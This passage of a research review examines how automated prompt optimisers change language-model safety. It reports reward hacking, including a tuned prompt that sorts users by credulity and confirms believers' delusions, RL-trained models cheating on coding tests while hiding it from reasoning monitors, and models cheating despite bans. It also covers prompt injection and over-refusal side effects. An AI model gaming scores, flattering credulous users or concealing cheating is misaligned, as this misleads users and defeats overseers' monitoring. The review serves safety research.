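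Comparing models from the same company removes some of the differences in training. In *HearsayBench* (2026), which uses human-rights scenarios, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability and 0.11 higher on avoiding harm. In both comparisons, a large gain in capability came with a small change in safety, but the direction of that change differed.

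### Reasoning and refusal

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which improves their results in mathematics and programming and might also give them a chance to notice that a request is harmful. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) tested 14 models on 2,680 harmful prompts in four languages, covering 335 categories of risk. An LLM judge gave 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, averaged 0.48, and the non-reasoning DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 0.52.

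Reasoning therefore brought no safety gain in this pair. The paper cautions against generalising from one pair, and V3.2 is also the newer model, so the two differ in more than reasoning. The averages also hide large differences in both directions. R1 was safer on weapons (0.47 against 0.27 for V3.2) but less safe on confidentiality (0.23 against 0.38). The MASK results favour reasoning, since Ren, Agarwal and colleagues found that R1 lied in 42.9% of cases and the earlier DeepSeek-V3 in 53.5%.

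GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00 on *AIR-BENCH Live*, but only because a filter on the companies' servers blocked every prompt before it reached the model. Because both models are very capable, including their scores would raise the correlation between capability and safety, even though neither model refused anything.

Varying the amount of reasoning in a single model is more informative. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) did this with several open models. When QwQ-32B's reasoning budget rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, its resistance to attempts to extract its secret instructions rose from around 60% to 80%. Resistance to prompt injection generally improved too, while results on harmful requests stayed about the same. However, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found only a marginal gain from turning on reasoning in Claude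 3.7 Sonnet and a negligible one from extending it in o3-mini. Reasoning may help some models against some attacks, but the evidence that it improves refusals is weaker.

### Why correlations across models do not predict the effect of tuning

Capability and safety scores can correlate strongly across models even when prompt tuning lowers the safety score of every model. Suppose a developer tunes a prompt for each of three models, and each tuned prompt raises capability by 5 points and lowers safety by 4.

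| Model | Capability and safety, starting prompt | Capability and safety, tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 and 60 | 55 and 56 |
| B | 60 and 70 | 65 and 66 |
| C | 70 and 80 | 75 and 76 |

Every tuning reduced safety by 4 points, even though the correlation between capability and safety scores across all six data points is 0.86. A straight line fitted to the data rises by 0.85 points of safety per point of capability, so it wrongly predicts that tuning will improve safety by about 4 points.

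The error comes from how the correlation is calculated. Each point's difference from the average capability is multiplied by its difference from the average safety, and the correlation has the same sign as the sum of these six products, which is 370. Differences between the models contribute 400, and tuning contributes −30. The models differ so much that tuning has little effect on the sum. With the same gain in capability, each tuning would have to lower safety by more than 53 points before the overall correlation fell to zero. Subtracting each model's average from its two points removes the differences between models, and the correlation becomes −1.

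In real data, a correlation across models can also disappear within them. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found that attacks succeeded less often where a model scored higher on MMLU, with a correlation of −0.47. After removing the average for each model and each language, the correlation was −0.03. Nguyen and colleagues found that models that take more steps on ordinary tasks are easier to hijack, with a correlation of about 0.50 across models. Across individual runs of the same model, it was about zero. Neither study varied the prompt to get its within-model figure, so these figures don't show whether tuning a prompt raises or lowers safety.

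Correlations across models also call for caution because the models differ in size, training data and safety training, none of which a prompt optimiser changes. Wang, Han and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores had different safety scores depending on who developed them. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between knowledge and safety averaged −0.14 for the blackmail scenarios and 0.26 for jailbreaks, and it was positive for some developers and negative for others. If training produces most of the link between ability and safety, someone who changes only the prompt has no reason to expect the same link.

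A prompt alone can, however, change safety substantially. Nguyen and colleagues added explicit instructions against prompt injection to five models, and the average rate of successful attacks fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. Task completion rose by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and fell by 16.9 for Gemma 3 12B. They wrote the instructions to prevent these attacks and chose attacks and tasks on which the models were vulnerable, so the figures do not predict what an optimiser would do. But safety improved on average while task completion rose in one model and fell in another, and no single correlation between the two could have predicted that.

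A developer could roughly estimate r in the drift formula from the prompts that the optimiser tries and rejects. These already have benchmark scores, so the developer would only need to run the safety test on each. Twenty prompts would give a noisy estimate, but it would at least be for the model the developer is using. Before-and-after tests, covered in a later section, measure the side effect of the chosen prompt directly.

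### Where doing the task better may improve safety

Some unsafe behaviour is incompetence, and a prompt that makes a model more competent may reduce it. Factual error is the best example, and the correlation of 0.81 for TruthfulQA fits this view. Within a single model, too, an instruction to read the annexes of an electricity contract can stop it quoting the wrong tariff. This applies to questions that the model can answer correctly with more care, but not if the score rises because the model guesses more.

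Following a stated policy is another plausible case. If the prompt tells the model never to disclose a customer's address, a model that follows instructions more reliably should leak fewer addresses. The success of the instructions against prompt injection supports this. The benefit depends on the tuned prompt still containing the policy and on the model giving the policy priority over any new instructions.

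Without such a policy, better instruction-following can make a model more vulnerable to prompt injection, because the planted text is also an instruction. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) compared three undefended Llama models and found that the best at following instructions was the easiest to hijack on every benchmark. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, yet attackers succeeded in 26.3%. It often treated the planted instructions as a necessary part of the user's task and carried them out too.

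The argument also fits poorly where safety means holding back. A model that is better at its task has no evident reason to refuse harmful requests more often, flatter users less or lie less under pressure, and more capable models tend to score worse on sycophancy and honesty. They also do not reliably limit themselves to the access they need. *FORTIS* (2026), which tests whether agents take more privileges than a task requires, found that moving to a larger model in the same family never improved all the results.

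Some safety scores measure both restraint and skill, which makes the opposing view hard to test. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 18 open models as planners for physical tasks. The share of workable plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while a measure of safe intention ranged only from 37.6% to 56.9%. The larger models looked safer mainly because more of their plans could be carried out. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks used by Wang, Han and colleagues, has the opposite bias because it counts failed attempts at harm as safe. The safest of the 18 models on that benchmark was Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest in the group. A prompt that made such a model more competent could lower its safety score without making it more willing to do harm, though the model would still be more dangerous to users.

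## Experiments with deliberately flawed scores

Experiments can show what an optimiser does to a single model, which comparisons between models cannot. A researcher deliberately writes a scoring rule that rewards some kind of bad behaviour, then examines how an optimiser responds to it. These experiments show what optimisers learn from a faulty score, but not how behaviour drifts when the score doesn't reward it. In terms of the drift formula, the researcher has built in a strong correlation between the score and the behaviour, whereas for a real benchmark and a behaviour such as refusal, nobody knows the correlation in advance.

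The experiments matter for side effects mainly because they bear on the claim that someone reading a tuned prompt should be able to find a bad instruction and delete it, since a prompt optimiser has to put what it learns into words. If the claim is right, side effects are less of a worry in prompts than in trained weights.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) showed in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that a model can exploit a faulty score without any change to its weights. They had one language model revise an essay repeatedly while a second rated it and gave feedback. The ratings rose, but human readers judged that the quality stayed the same or fell. The judge's ordinary errors were enough to cause this, without a deliberately planted fault. The severity depended on the size of the model and on how much context the writer and the judge shared. The damage in such a loop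 is confined to one essay, but a bad instruction in a tuned prompt also affects later conversations.

### Three tasks with planted faults

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran GEPA on three tasks, each with a scoring rule they had deliberately made exploitable.

| Environment | Task | Planted fault | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions, half of which carry a hint towards a wrong answer | The rule rewards the hinted answer where there is a hint, and the correct answer elsewhere | Copying the hint |
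| Targeted Sycophancy | Reply to simulated users who bring false or speculative ideas, with notes on how each has treated AI advice before | The rule rewards agreeing with users who trust AI uncritically, but not with sceptical ones | Judging how credulous a user is and confirming the delusions of the credulous |
| Word Chain | Build a chain of words in which neighbours form familiar phrases (rock, roll, dice), then criticise it | An LLM judge reads the criticism and may reject a link because the model admitted a flaw | Insisting that the chain is sound |

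Word Chain is the most realistic of the three, because developers use LLM judges that read a model's comments on its own work. A hint that raises the score only when it is wrong is more contrived, but it makes the gap between the score and the true result easy to calculate.

In a hypothetical run of 100 questions, 50 have hints, and the model knows the answers to 80% of each half. If it ignores the hints, it gets 80 questions right but scores only about 40, because the rule counts correct answers to the hinted questions as wrong. If it copies every hint, its score rises to 90, but the number it gets right falls to 40.

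The tuned prompt for Targeted Sycophancy sets out the exploit as a procedure. The model must first check the notes on the user to decide whether that person is a sceptic, who consults doctors or lawyers and cross-checks advice, or a believer, who follows AI advice without review. It should explain a sceptic's suspicion as a delusion, a reaction to stress or an error of reasoning. It should confirm a believer's suspicion as objectively true and support it with talk of covert surveillance, embedded technology or quantum mechanics. In the sample replies, the model tells the sceptic that brains find patterns in noise, and tells the believer that industrial surveillance is real and that signal-blocking pouches may help.

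The same prompt contains many instructions with no obvious connection to the exploit, such as to avoid section headings and to bold the first words of most paragraphs. Tuned prompts from this environment also often advise referring sceptical users to a mental health professional. This matches a legitimate requirement in the scoring rule that replies to those users suggest talking to a human. A reader can therefore infer from a tuned prompt some of what its scoring rule rewards, both good and bad.

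### Tuned prompts compared with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) changes a model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Biddulph and Carroll used RL to train models on the same three environments and compared them with GEPA-prompted models across a range of hacking rates. They checked whether the GEPA-tuned prompt described the exploit and whether the RL-trained model mentioned it in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

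A "significant majority" of the tuned prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hacking strategy. The RL models that hacked about as often mentioned it less consistently. This difference appeared in all three environments, but the study's written summary doesn't give the rates. In Targeted Sycophancy, the RL models sometimes wrote that they did not believe the user's theory, but they very rarely wrote that their answer depended on the user's trust in AI.

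The choice of tasks favours the prompts. Biddulph and Carroll deliberately picked exploits that a model can carry out without planning and so has little need to write about. They note that hacking in programming tasks usually shows up in the reasoning because it takes several steps.

More recent work on programming suggests that that choice does not fully explain the RL side of the comparison. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four models with RL on coding tasks and told them about ways to cheat the tests. Prohibiting cheating in the system prompt delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it, and the models' reasoning often hid or disguised the cheating when it was prohibited. In a second experiment, the models learned about the test environment from synthetic documents, and the system prompt did not mention cheating. All four still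 learned to cheat, and a monitor that read only their reasoning could miss it.

A monitor can catch every dishonest reply only if the reasoning mentions the exploit every time. But a few mentions among hundreds of transcripts may be enough to show that a model has learned an exploit, so occasional mentions are more useful than the comparison suggests. The prompt still has one clear advantage, which is that an instruction for rare cases is there from the start, whereas reasoning is available only for tasks that have already come up.

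### Deleting the exploit

In the next step, which Biddulph and Carroll call prompt sanitisation, a language model removes the passages of the tuned prompt that describe the exploit. After sanitisation, hacking generally became less frequent, the score fell and true performance rose. In their example from Targeted Sycophancy, sanitisation removes the instructions for sorting users and for responding to believers. The remaining instructions, which now apply to all users, tell the model to say that there is no scientific evidence, cite psychology and stress, and recommend professional help.

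In the invented hint example, a perfect sanitisation would lower the score from 90 back to 40 and raise the number of correct answers from 40 back to 80. A developer who saw only the score would reject the better prompt. An optimiser restarted from the sanitised prompt under the same scoring rule would also be rewarded for putting the exploit back. Sanitisation therefore works as a last step before deployment, but a developer who plans to keep optimising has to repair the score. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that tuned prompts can also guide this repair. If a prompt mentions hints, they should be removed from the data, and if it recommends confident commentary, the judge should not see the commentary.

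In a few cases the sanitising model removed the main description of the exploit but left text that still caused some of it. Biddulph and Carroll report three kinds of remnant:

- Sample replies that show the exploit can teach it without any explanation.
- In the hint environment, some hints took the form of a fake Python script that appeared to grade the answer. A sentence describing the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often.
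- In Targeted Sycophancy, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model confirm users' beliefs with pseudoscience.

Hacking still fell in these cases, though not to zero. Biddulph and Carroll expect that a careful reader of the prompt would notice such oddities. That may be too optimistic, because they knew which fault they had planted. Someone who does not know that the data contain fake grading scripts has no particular reason to object to a sentence about a grading script.

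### When reading the prompt is not enough

The case for reading prompts is strongest when the optimiser had to write its strategy into them. A model does not normally sort users by credulity and encourage the delusions of half of them. GEPA could not change the model's weights, so to produce this behaviour it had to write the sorting rule into the prompt, where a reader would easily notice it.

If the model already exploits the judge without being told to, the optimiser does not need to write the exploit into the prompt. This happened in an early version of Word Chain. The task asked the model to explain "with a ruthlessly critical eye" how strong each phrase was, but even before optimisation the model often exploited the judge by writing no criticism at all. To study what the optimiser learned, Biddulph and Carroll had to reword the task to ask for as many reasons as possible why each phrase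 might be invalid.

Banning cheating in the prompt doesn't always prevent it either. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three puzzles, including Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, in which they could cheat by finding the hidden solution or using a bug. The prompts ranged from the bare rules of the game to an explicit ban on hacking, and some models still cheated under the ban. Each combination of model, puzzle and type of prompt had only ten games, so the individual rates are rough, but any cheating under a ban shows that a model can misbehave even when nothing in its prompt encourages it to.

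Checking only the tuned prompt for side effects leaves a serious gap, because it doesn't show what the optimiser deleted. Many models guess by default when they are unsure, and an instruction to admit ignorance reduces this. If an optimiser drops that instruction, the guessing returns, but nothing in the tuned prompt mentions guessing. Developers should compare the tuned prompt with the starting prompt to find such deletions, though they still have to work out what the deleted instruction did.

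The other weak point is text that looks harmless, such as the remarks about honey and dolphins and Moon's request for brevity. At the extreme, *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) showed that an unintelligible string can often make a model behave much as an ordinary prompt does. Biddulph and Carroll never saw a completely unreadable prompt from GEPA and do not expect one unless somebody trains the rewriting model to produce it. That seems reasonable, since a language model drafts GEPA's revisions in ordinary prose, but the remnants show that such prose can also have hidden effects.

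Long prompts are harder to read. Biddulph and Carroll also developed a way to shorten tuned prompts by removing instructions that do not help the score. This makes an exploit easier to see, because the remaining instructions all help the score. The method is less suitable for finding side effects, because it would cut a sentence that changes how the model handles medical questions but does nothing for the benchmark. Deploying the shortened prompt could also cause a new side effect if one of the removed sentences was a safety instruction. A developer looking for side effects should read the full prompt and test the version that users will get.

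Even when the score has no deliberate flaw, tuned prompts can change behaviour in ways that are readable but easy to overlook. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) compared their own optimiser with TextGrad, an older one that revises prompts using a model's written criticism. They used 148 instruction-following prompts that GPT-4o did not always satisfy. An LLM judge flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's for gaming the criteria. TextGrad's prompts also grew to up to 14.7 times their original length.

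*PrefPO*, Distyl AI's own post about the work, gives the example of a task that required at least 50 sentences. TextGrad's prompt asked for 65, which leaves a margin in case the model stops early. Other prompts banned far more words than the task did. Distyl AI warns that such prompts are hard to spot because they look reasonable.

"Hacking" may be too strong a word for the 65 sentences, which satisfy a request for at least 50. The extra length looks more like a side effect, since sentences beyond the fiftieth make no difference to the automatic check but give the user 30% more text than the minimum. The two percentages need some caution, because the makers of one optimiser tuned the judge that assessed both. The example is still useful because it involves an ordinary score and a change that nobody asked for. A reader would see the change immediately with the original number at hand, but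 not from the tuned prompt alone.

### Whether prompt optimisers find fewer exploits

Prompt optimisation might also be safer if it were worse than RL at finding faults in the score. In two of Biddulph and Carroll's three environments, no tuned prompt scored as high as RL. Showing GEPA sample transcripts from an RL-trained model closed part of the gap, even when the transcripts left out the model's reasoning. A weaker optimiser does less damage, but it is also less useful for detecting faults, because a fault that GEPA misses will not appear in its prompt.

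Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared RL with methods that don't change the model's weights on 72 simulated systems of rules. Of these, 32 reconstruct real regulations as they stood before legislators or regulators closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 are versions of those set in fictional worlds. In each round the model reads the rules, the points on offer and a list of loopholes already closed, then writes a plan, without being asked to look for loopholes. A second model simulates the outcome and awards points. Each loophole the model successfully exploits is added to the list, so later plans can't reuse it.

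All the methods were allowed the same number of attempts. Best-of-n uses them all at once, sampling many plans from the unchanged model. IterPrompt prompts the same model repeatedly with the growing list. EvoPrompt has a model combine and mutate earlier candidates. The table gives the percentage of known loopholes that each method found.

| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Fictional versions |
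|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| IterPrompt | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| EvoPrompt | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| RL | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

RL led on the real regulations, but EvoPrompt was slightly ahead on the planted loopholes, and both EvoPrompt and best-of-n clearly beat RL on the fictional ones. Averaged over all 72 systems, RL found about 56% of the loopholes and EvoPrompt about 55%. On the real regulations, however, an LLM judge rated the feasibility of RL's plans at 2.80 out of 4 and EvoPrompt's at 1.91. The researchers also trained a model with RL only on the real regulations. In each of the other two sets, it found over 15 percentage points more of the loopholes than RL trained directly on that set, although that figure comes from the best of several checkpoints.

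Liu, Mou and colleagues also report a 25-fold gap between RL and IterPrompt in a single environment about social media engagement. The gap is in points scored, and one exploit can produce an enormous score in an environment that awards a point for every thousand views. The figure is therefore not evidence that RL finds 25 times as many exploits.

The comparison applies only loosely to GEPA or MIPROv2, because best-of-n and IterPrompt search for good plans and don't produce a tuned prompt for later users. It still shows that a method can find many loopholes without changing the weights. Wahi gives a reason not to expect a fixed ranking between training and prompting. If training can reach every behaviour that prompting can, its worst possible exploit is at least as bad as prompting's, but a given training run may never find it.

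Liu, Mou and colleagues also found that their model often refused direct requests for loopholes, but when the task was to earn points, it produced them and almost never refused. When they later asked it to review the loopholes that RL had found, it recognised only 37% as exploitative. A language model used to sanitise prompts will therefore probably miss some exploits, particularly those that use procedural ambiguity instead of openly unethical wording.

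Whether an optimiser exploits a fault also depends on how often it meets it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this for RL on mathematics problems, using LLM judges that sometimes accept an opening bracket or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. Their measure, called exposure, is the number of wrongly rewarded responses to expect per training step:

> exposure = responses per step × share of responses that show the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

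With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of responses and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1 (256 × 0.02 × 0.6). One that appears in 0.5% and passes 90% of the time has an exposure of about 1.2, so the model exploits the first pattern sooner even though the judge accepts the second more often. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six. The researchers had to add the patterns through fine-tuning to observe this, because the original model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses and exploited nothing within 300 steps.

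Prompt optimisers may behave differently, because GEPA's reflection model reads the scores and can propose an exploit that the target model has never tried, although it still needs a clue. Half the questions in Hinted MMLU carry a hint, so 87.5% of random batches contain at least one at GEPA's default batch size of three. A fault that affected one question in a hundred would appear in only about 3% of batches, so GEPA's success with the planted hints is weak evidence of how often it would find such a rare fault.

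## Tests of behaviour before and after optimisation

A developer can measure a side effect directly by running the same test under the starting prompt and the tuned prompt. Few researchers have published such comparisons for an automated optimiser, and most of those comparisons are small.

### Requirements that the score leaves out

The most careful test so far is *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (Han and Kim, 2026). Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and statistical tests in advance, then ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad on three tasks: HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs; SQuAD 2.0, which tests reading comprehension; and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 revised the prompts.

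For the two question-answering tasks, the starting prompt stated four requirements that the score ignored:

- output one JSON object (structured text for other software to read) and nothing else;
- on HotpotQA, cite the titles of the paragraphs that support the answer;
- write "UNANSWERABLE" if the paragraphs do not contain enough information;
- keep the answer to 20 words.

The optimisers could rewrite all of this, and they saw only whether answers matched the reference. Han and Kim then compared responses to each test question under both prompts. A requirement that the model met before tuning and broke afterwards is a new violation, and the reverse is a repair:

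> net regression = (new violations − repairs) / number of test questions

Running the starting prompt twice gave new violations on at most 0.7% of questions, so random variation was small. The table shows the HotpotQA results under two response-length limits, averaged over three runs per optimiser.

| HotpotQA | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, 200-token limit | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
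| Responses without a readable JSON object, 200 tokens | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| Net regression in citations, 200 tokens | – | 22.3 points | 41.6 points | 10.7 points |
| Correct answers, 1,024-token limit | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| Net regression in citations, 1,024 tokens | – | −3.6 points | −3.3 points | −2.2 points |

In the planned analysis, citation violations rose sharply under all three optimisers, mainly because the 200-token limit cut responses off. The tuned prompts had led the model to reason at length before answering, so many responses hit the limit before the JSON object appeared. Han and Kim counted each such response as breaking every content requirement, which produced 1,092 of the 1,110 new citation violations. With the longer limit, the unreadable responses disappeared, citations were slightly better than under the starting prompt, and accuracy rose further.

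One side effect remained at 1,024 tokens. Under the tuned prompts, between 26% and 62% of responses put reasoning before the JSON object, compared with 2.7% under the starting prompt, even though the tuned prompts still asked for the object alone. Each of these responses causes an error in software that expects only the object, unless the software is written to skip the extra text. The starting prompt also caused a format fault, usually a code fence around the object, but a program can easily strip that.

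Han and Kim's abstention result is the most relevant to the earlier worked example, in which the instruction "Never say you don't know" raises the benchmark score. They tuned only on answerable questions, so abstaining never earned a point. They then tested the model on HotpotQA questions with the supporting paragraphs removed. With the longer limit, the model abstained on 89.3% of these under the starting prompt and on 87.8% to 90.4% under the tuned prompts. On SQuAD 2.0, tuning reduced failures to abstain.

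A likely reason is that guessing did little to raise scores on this benchmark. The answer to each tuning question was in the text, so a model that abstained only when the text lacked the answer would lose no points. The electricity supplier's benchmark also contains only answerable questions, but its starting prompt made the model give up too early, so an optimiser could raise the score by discouraging abstention.

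Han and Kim also checked whether optimisation had deleted instructions. The key phrase of a requirement survived in 61 of 63 cases, which is evidence against the worry that optimisers routinely delete instructions that do not raise the score. But they searched only for the phrase, so they would miss a new sentence contradicting the requirement.

These findings cover one model and small searches of 1 to 10 distinct prompts. Han and Kim did the analysis that explained the regressions only after seeing the data. They estimate that the study could have missed a net regression smaller than about 15 points, so it is encouraging that they found no damage to citations and abstention, but this doesn't rule out moderate damage. None of the requirements concerned harmful requests or hidden instructions.

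### Grounding and bias

Tuning on many tasks at once makes the score cover more behaviours, but others can still get worse. Choi, Baek and Hwang (2025), in *System Prompt Optimization with Meta-Learning*, tuned a single system prompt on a mixture of tasks and tested it on 14 others. The average score rose from 32.2 to 41.4, and both safety tasks improved, one from 21.2 to 24.9 and the other from 28.7 to 37.6. But scores on the two grounding tasks, which test whether answers are based on supplied text, fell by about a third, from 15.1 to 9.5 and from 11.6 to 7.7.

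When Choi and colleagues tuned a separate prompt for each domain, the grounding scores rose to 19.1 and 13.7, which shows that the model could do better on those tasks with a different prompt. The shared prompt did well on average because large gains elsewhere, including 24.5 to 32.1 points on the three review-analysis tasks, outweighed losses of 4 to 6 points.

The closest test for bias is a small part of *Fair on the Surface?* (2026), a study of language models that recommend films and other products. Its researchers tuned a system prompt on film recommendations that contained no information about fairness. They then gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of requests that differed only in the user's stated gender, and compared the results with those from two untuned prompts. The size of the differences between genders varied with the prompt, but the overall pattern stayed much the same, so tuning neither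 created nor removed the bias. The comparison covers one model, one data set and one attribute, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of bias.

### Prompt injection

*Does DSPy prompt optimization weaken adversarial robustness?* (Imran Ahamed, 2026) tests whether tuning an agent for accuracy makes it easier to hijack. Ahamed used AgentDojo, a benchmark from ETH Zurich that plants malicious instructions in the emails, files and calendar entries an agent reads. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, by then an old model, and the test covered five user tasks, one malicious goal and two forms of attack. He tuned the agent on synthetic questions about the same inbox and calendar, without any attacks, then measured utility, the share of user tasks the agent completes, and security, the share of runs in which the attack fails.

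On the harder attack, security was 80% without tuning. Ahamed first ran each optimiser once, and security fell to 60% with both BootstrapFewShot and MIPROv2. In the first version of the post, he ranked BootstrapFewShot first, MIPROv2 second and GEPA third. He then repeated the optimisation with two more random seeds and added a correction at the top of the post on 26 June 2026. Over the three seeds, security was lowest with BootstrapFewShot, at 60%, and was 73.3% with both MIPROv2 and GEPA. He withdrew the ranking and now describes the fall in security as suggestive.

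Even that may be generous. Five tasks, one malicious goal and three seeds make 15 runs for each optimiser and attack. On that count the percentages correspond to the following:

| Agent | Attacks that failed | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 12 of 15 | 80% |
| MIPROv2 | 11 of 15 | 73.3% |
| GEPA | 11 of 15 | 73.3% |
| BootstrapFewShot | 9 of 15 | 60% |

MIPROv2 and GEPA each differ from the untuned agent by one run, and BootstrapFewShot differs by three. If tuning had no effect, a gap of at least three runs in either direction would still occur about 43% of the time (Fisher's exact test). That test treats the 15 runs as independent, but they are five tasks repeated three times, so they probably contain less information than 15 separate tasks would.

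The second problem, which more runs would not solve, is that the untuned agent completed no tasks on any seed (0% utility), because it called the wrong tools or gave the right ones wrong arguments. An agent that never opens the email with the planted instruction can't obey it. Suppose an untuned agent reads the planted text in 40% of runs and a tuned agent reads it in 80%, and each obeys it half the time it reads it. The attacks succeed in 20% and 40% of runs, so security falls from 80% to 60% even though both agents are equally likely to obey the text once they read it.

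Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe a related ambiguity in *SecFid*. A benchmark that records only whether an attack worked counts a model as secure whether it treats the planted instruction as ordinary data or suppresses the text altogether. A fairer comparison for Ahamed's question would start with an agent that can already do the tasks, and would count attacks only in runs where the agent had read the planted text.

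With the easier attack, however, BootstrapFewShot raised utility from 0% to 60% while security stayed at 100%, so an agent can become more capable without yielding to every attack. Ahamed suggests that tuning fits the prompt closely to its training examples and leaves the agent vulnerable to unfamiliar input, but the experiment doesn't distinguish this from the simpler explanation that the tuned agent reads more.

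Ahamed is a co-founder of VEZRAN, which builds AI agents for cybersecurity, so he has a commercial interest in the risk he is measuring. But he has published his code and raw data, and the correction weakened his own headline finding. He planned a larger run with about 20 user tasks per condition, four sets of tasks, four attacks and three seeds, but does not appear to have published results from it. He raises a good question about optimisation and prompt injection, but his results so far do not settle it.

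### Adding safety to the objective

If a developer adds a behaviour to the score, the optimiser has a reason to preserve it. An early attempt came from Sinha, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Safest*, which scored prompts on both task performance and security. The method, SoS, works in stages:

1. A language model writes many rewordings of a simple starting prompt.
2. It revises the prompts using feedback about one objective, for example harmful requests that the target model helped with, until the gains stop.
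3. It does the same for the other objective, starting from the improved prompts.
4. It combines pairs of prompts, then ranks the results by a weighted sum of the two scores.

After each stage, SoS keeps a prompt only if it is the best on one objective among prompts that do about equally well on the other. Working on the objectives in turn ("interleaving") lets the security revisions build on prompts that already do the task well.

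Sinha and colleagues used six simple tasks, including classifying sentiment, sorting animals and reasoning about coloured objects, with 50 test examples each. To test security, they used 150 harmful requests from SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark, and a second model judged the responses. Most experiments used GPT-3.5. On three of the tasks, they compared SoS with four optimisers that target only performance.

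| Optimiser | Sentiment: task, security | Spelling: task, security | Animals: task, security |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhaseEvo | 0.94, 0.63 | 0.72, 0.41 | 0.96, 0.48 |
| APE | 0.93, 0.96 | 0.69, 0.30 | 0.79, 1.00 |
| PromptBreeder | 0.93, 1.00 | 0.71, 0.63 | 1.00, 0.96 |
| InstructZero | 0.93, 0.98 | 0.51, 0.36 | 0.82, 0.91 |
| SoS, equal weights | 0.93, 1.00 | 0.61, 0.93 | 0.99, 0.99 |

The twelve prompts tuned for performance alone scored from 0.30 to 1.00 on security, and half scored above 0.9. Their security depended on the task and the optimiser, and the developer could not have predicted it from the task score. SoS reliably scored above 0.9 on security, but on the spelling task its performance was about ten points below that of the best alternatives.

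The table has no row for the untuned prompt, so it doesn't show whether tuning for performance lowered security. PhaseEvo's 0.41 on the spelling task could be lower than, higher than or the same as the untuned prompt's score. The five optimisers also differ in more than their objectives. Sinha and colleagues print two sentiment prompts that allow a cleaner comparison. The one tuned for performance contains only a classification instruction and scores 0.27 on security, while the one tuned for both adds a sentence limiting help to legal and ethical tasks and scores 0.98. Both have a task score of 0.93, so on this task the higher security score did not come with lower measured performance.

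Optimising for a security score can also cause side effects. Another of the published SoS prompts tells a sentiment classifier to accept only inputs about "positive and constructive topics". With this prompt, the model might refuse to classify an angry review of a faulty car seat, even though the review is a valid input. Neither objective includes a direct test of over-refusal.

The choice of prompt also depends on how the developer combines the scores. SoS returned five spelling prompts, and the first, with 0.61 on the task and 0.93 on security, ranks highest when both count equally. If the task gets 80% of the weight, the fourth prompt ranks highest, with 0.69 and 0.80. If the developer requires at least 0.9 on security and then picks the best task score, the second prompt is chosen, with 0.64 and 0.90. A weighted sum allows any loss of security if the task score rises enough, while a minimum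 excludes every prompt below the chosen level.

*SAPO* (Boateng, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) maximises task performance subject to security constraints. The paper reports perfect security scores and an overall task accuracy at least 2.6% above single-objective methods. A model that also refuses harmless requests could still get a perfect security score, so developers need to measure those refusals separately.

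*MAS-Guard* (2026) limits false alarms while tuning guardrail prompts, which tell a model to detect unsafe content. The optimiser maximises the average of two rates, the share of unsafe items flagged and the share of safe items passed, but the prompt may wrongly flag at most 1% of safe items. Suppose one prompt flags 98% of unsafe items and 10% of safe ones, while another flags 85% of unsafe items and 1% of safe ones. The first has the higher average, 94% against 92%, but it exceeds the cap, so the optimiser selects the second.

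Han and Kim first tried to constrain optimisation with a filter that accepted a tuned prompt only if it showed no net regression on any requirement. On HotpotQA, with the 200-token limit, the filter rejected all 21 candidates and returned the starting prompt every time, so the whole gain in accuracy was lost. In three runs even the starting prompt failed when Han and Kim scored it a second time, because one or two answers had changed by chance. A rule that allows no apparent regression will often reject harmless prompts, and each added requirement makes such a mistake more likely.

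Han and Kim's second method gave zero points during tuning to any response that broke a requirement. GEPA's tuned prompts then produced correctly formatted responses 73.7% of the time, up from 19.2%, while accuracy fell from 53.6% to 47.4%. MIPROv2 accepted no new prompt and returned the starting one in all six question-answering runs. The starting prompt broke the format rule on over 90% of questions, so the optimiser started with a score close to zero. Han and Kim present both methods as simple baselines, and better designs may avoid these failures.

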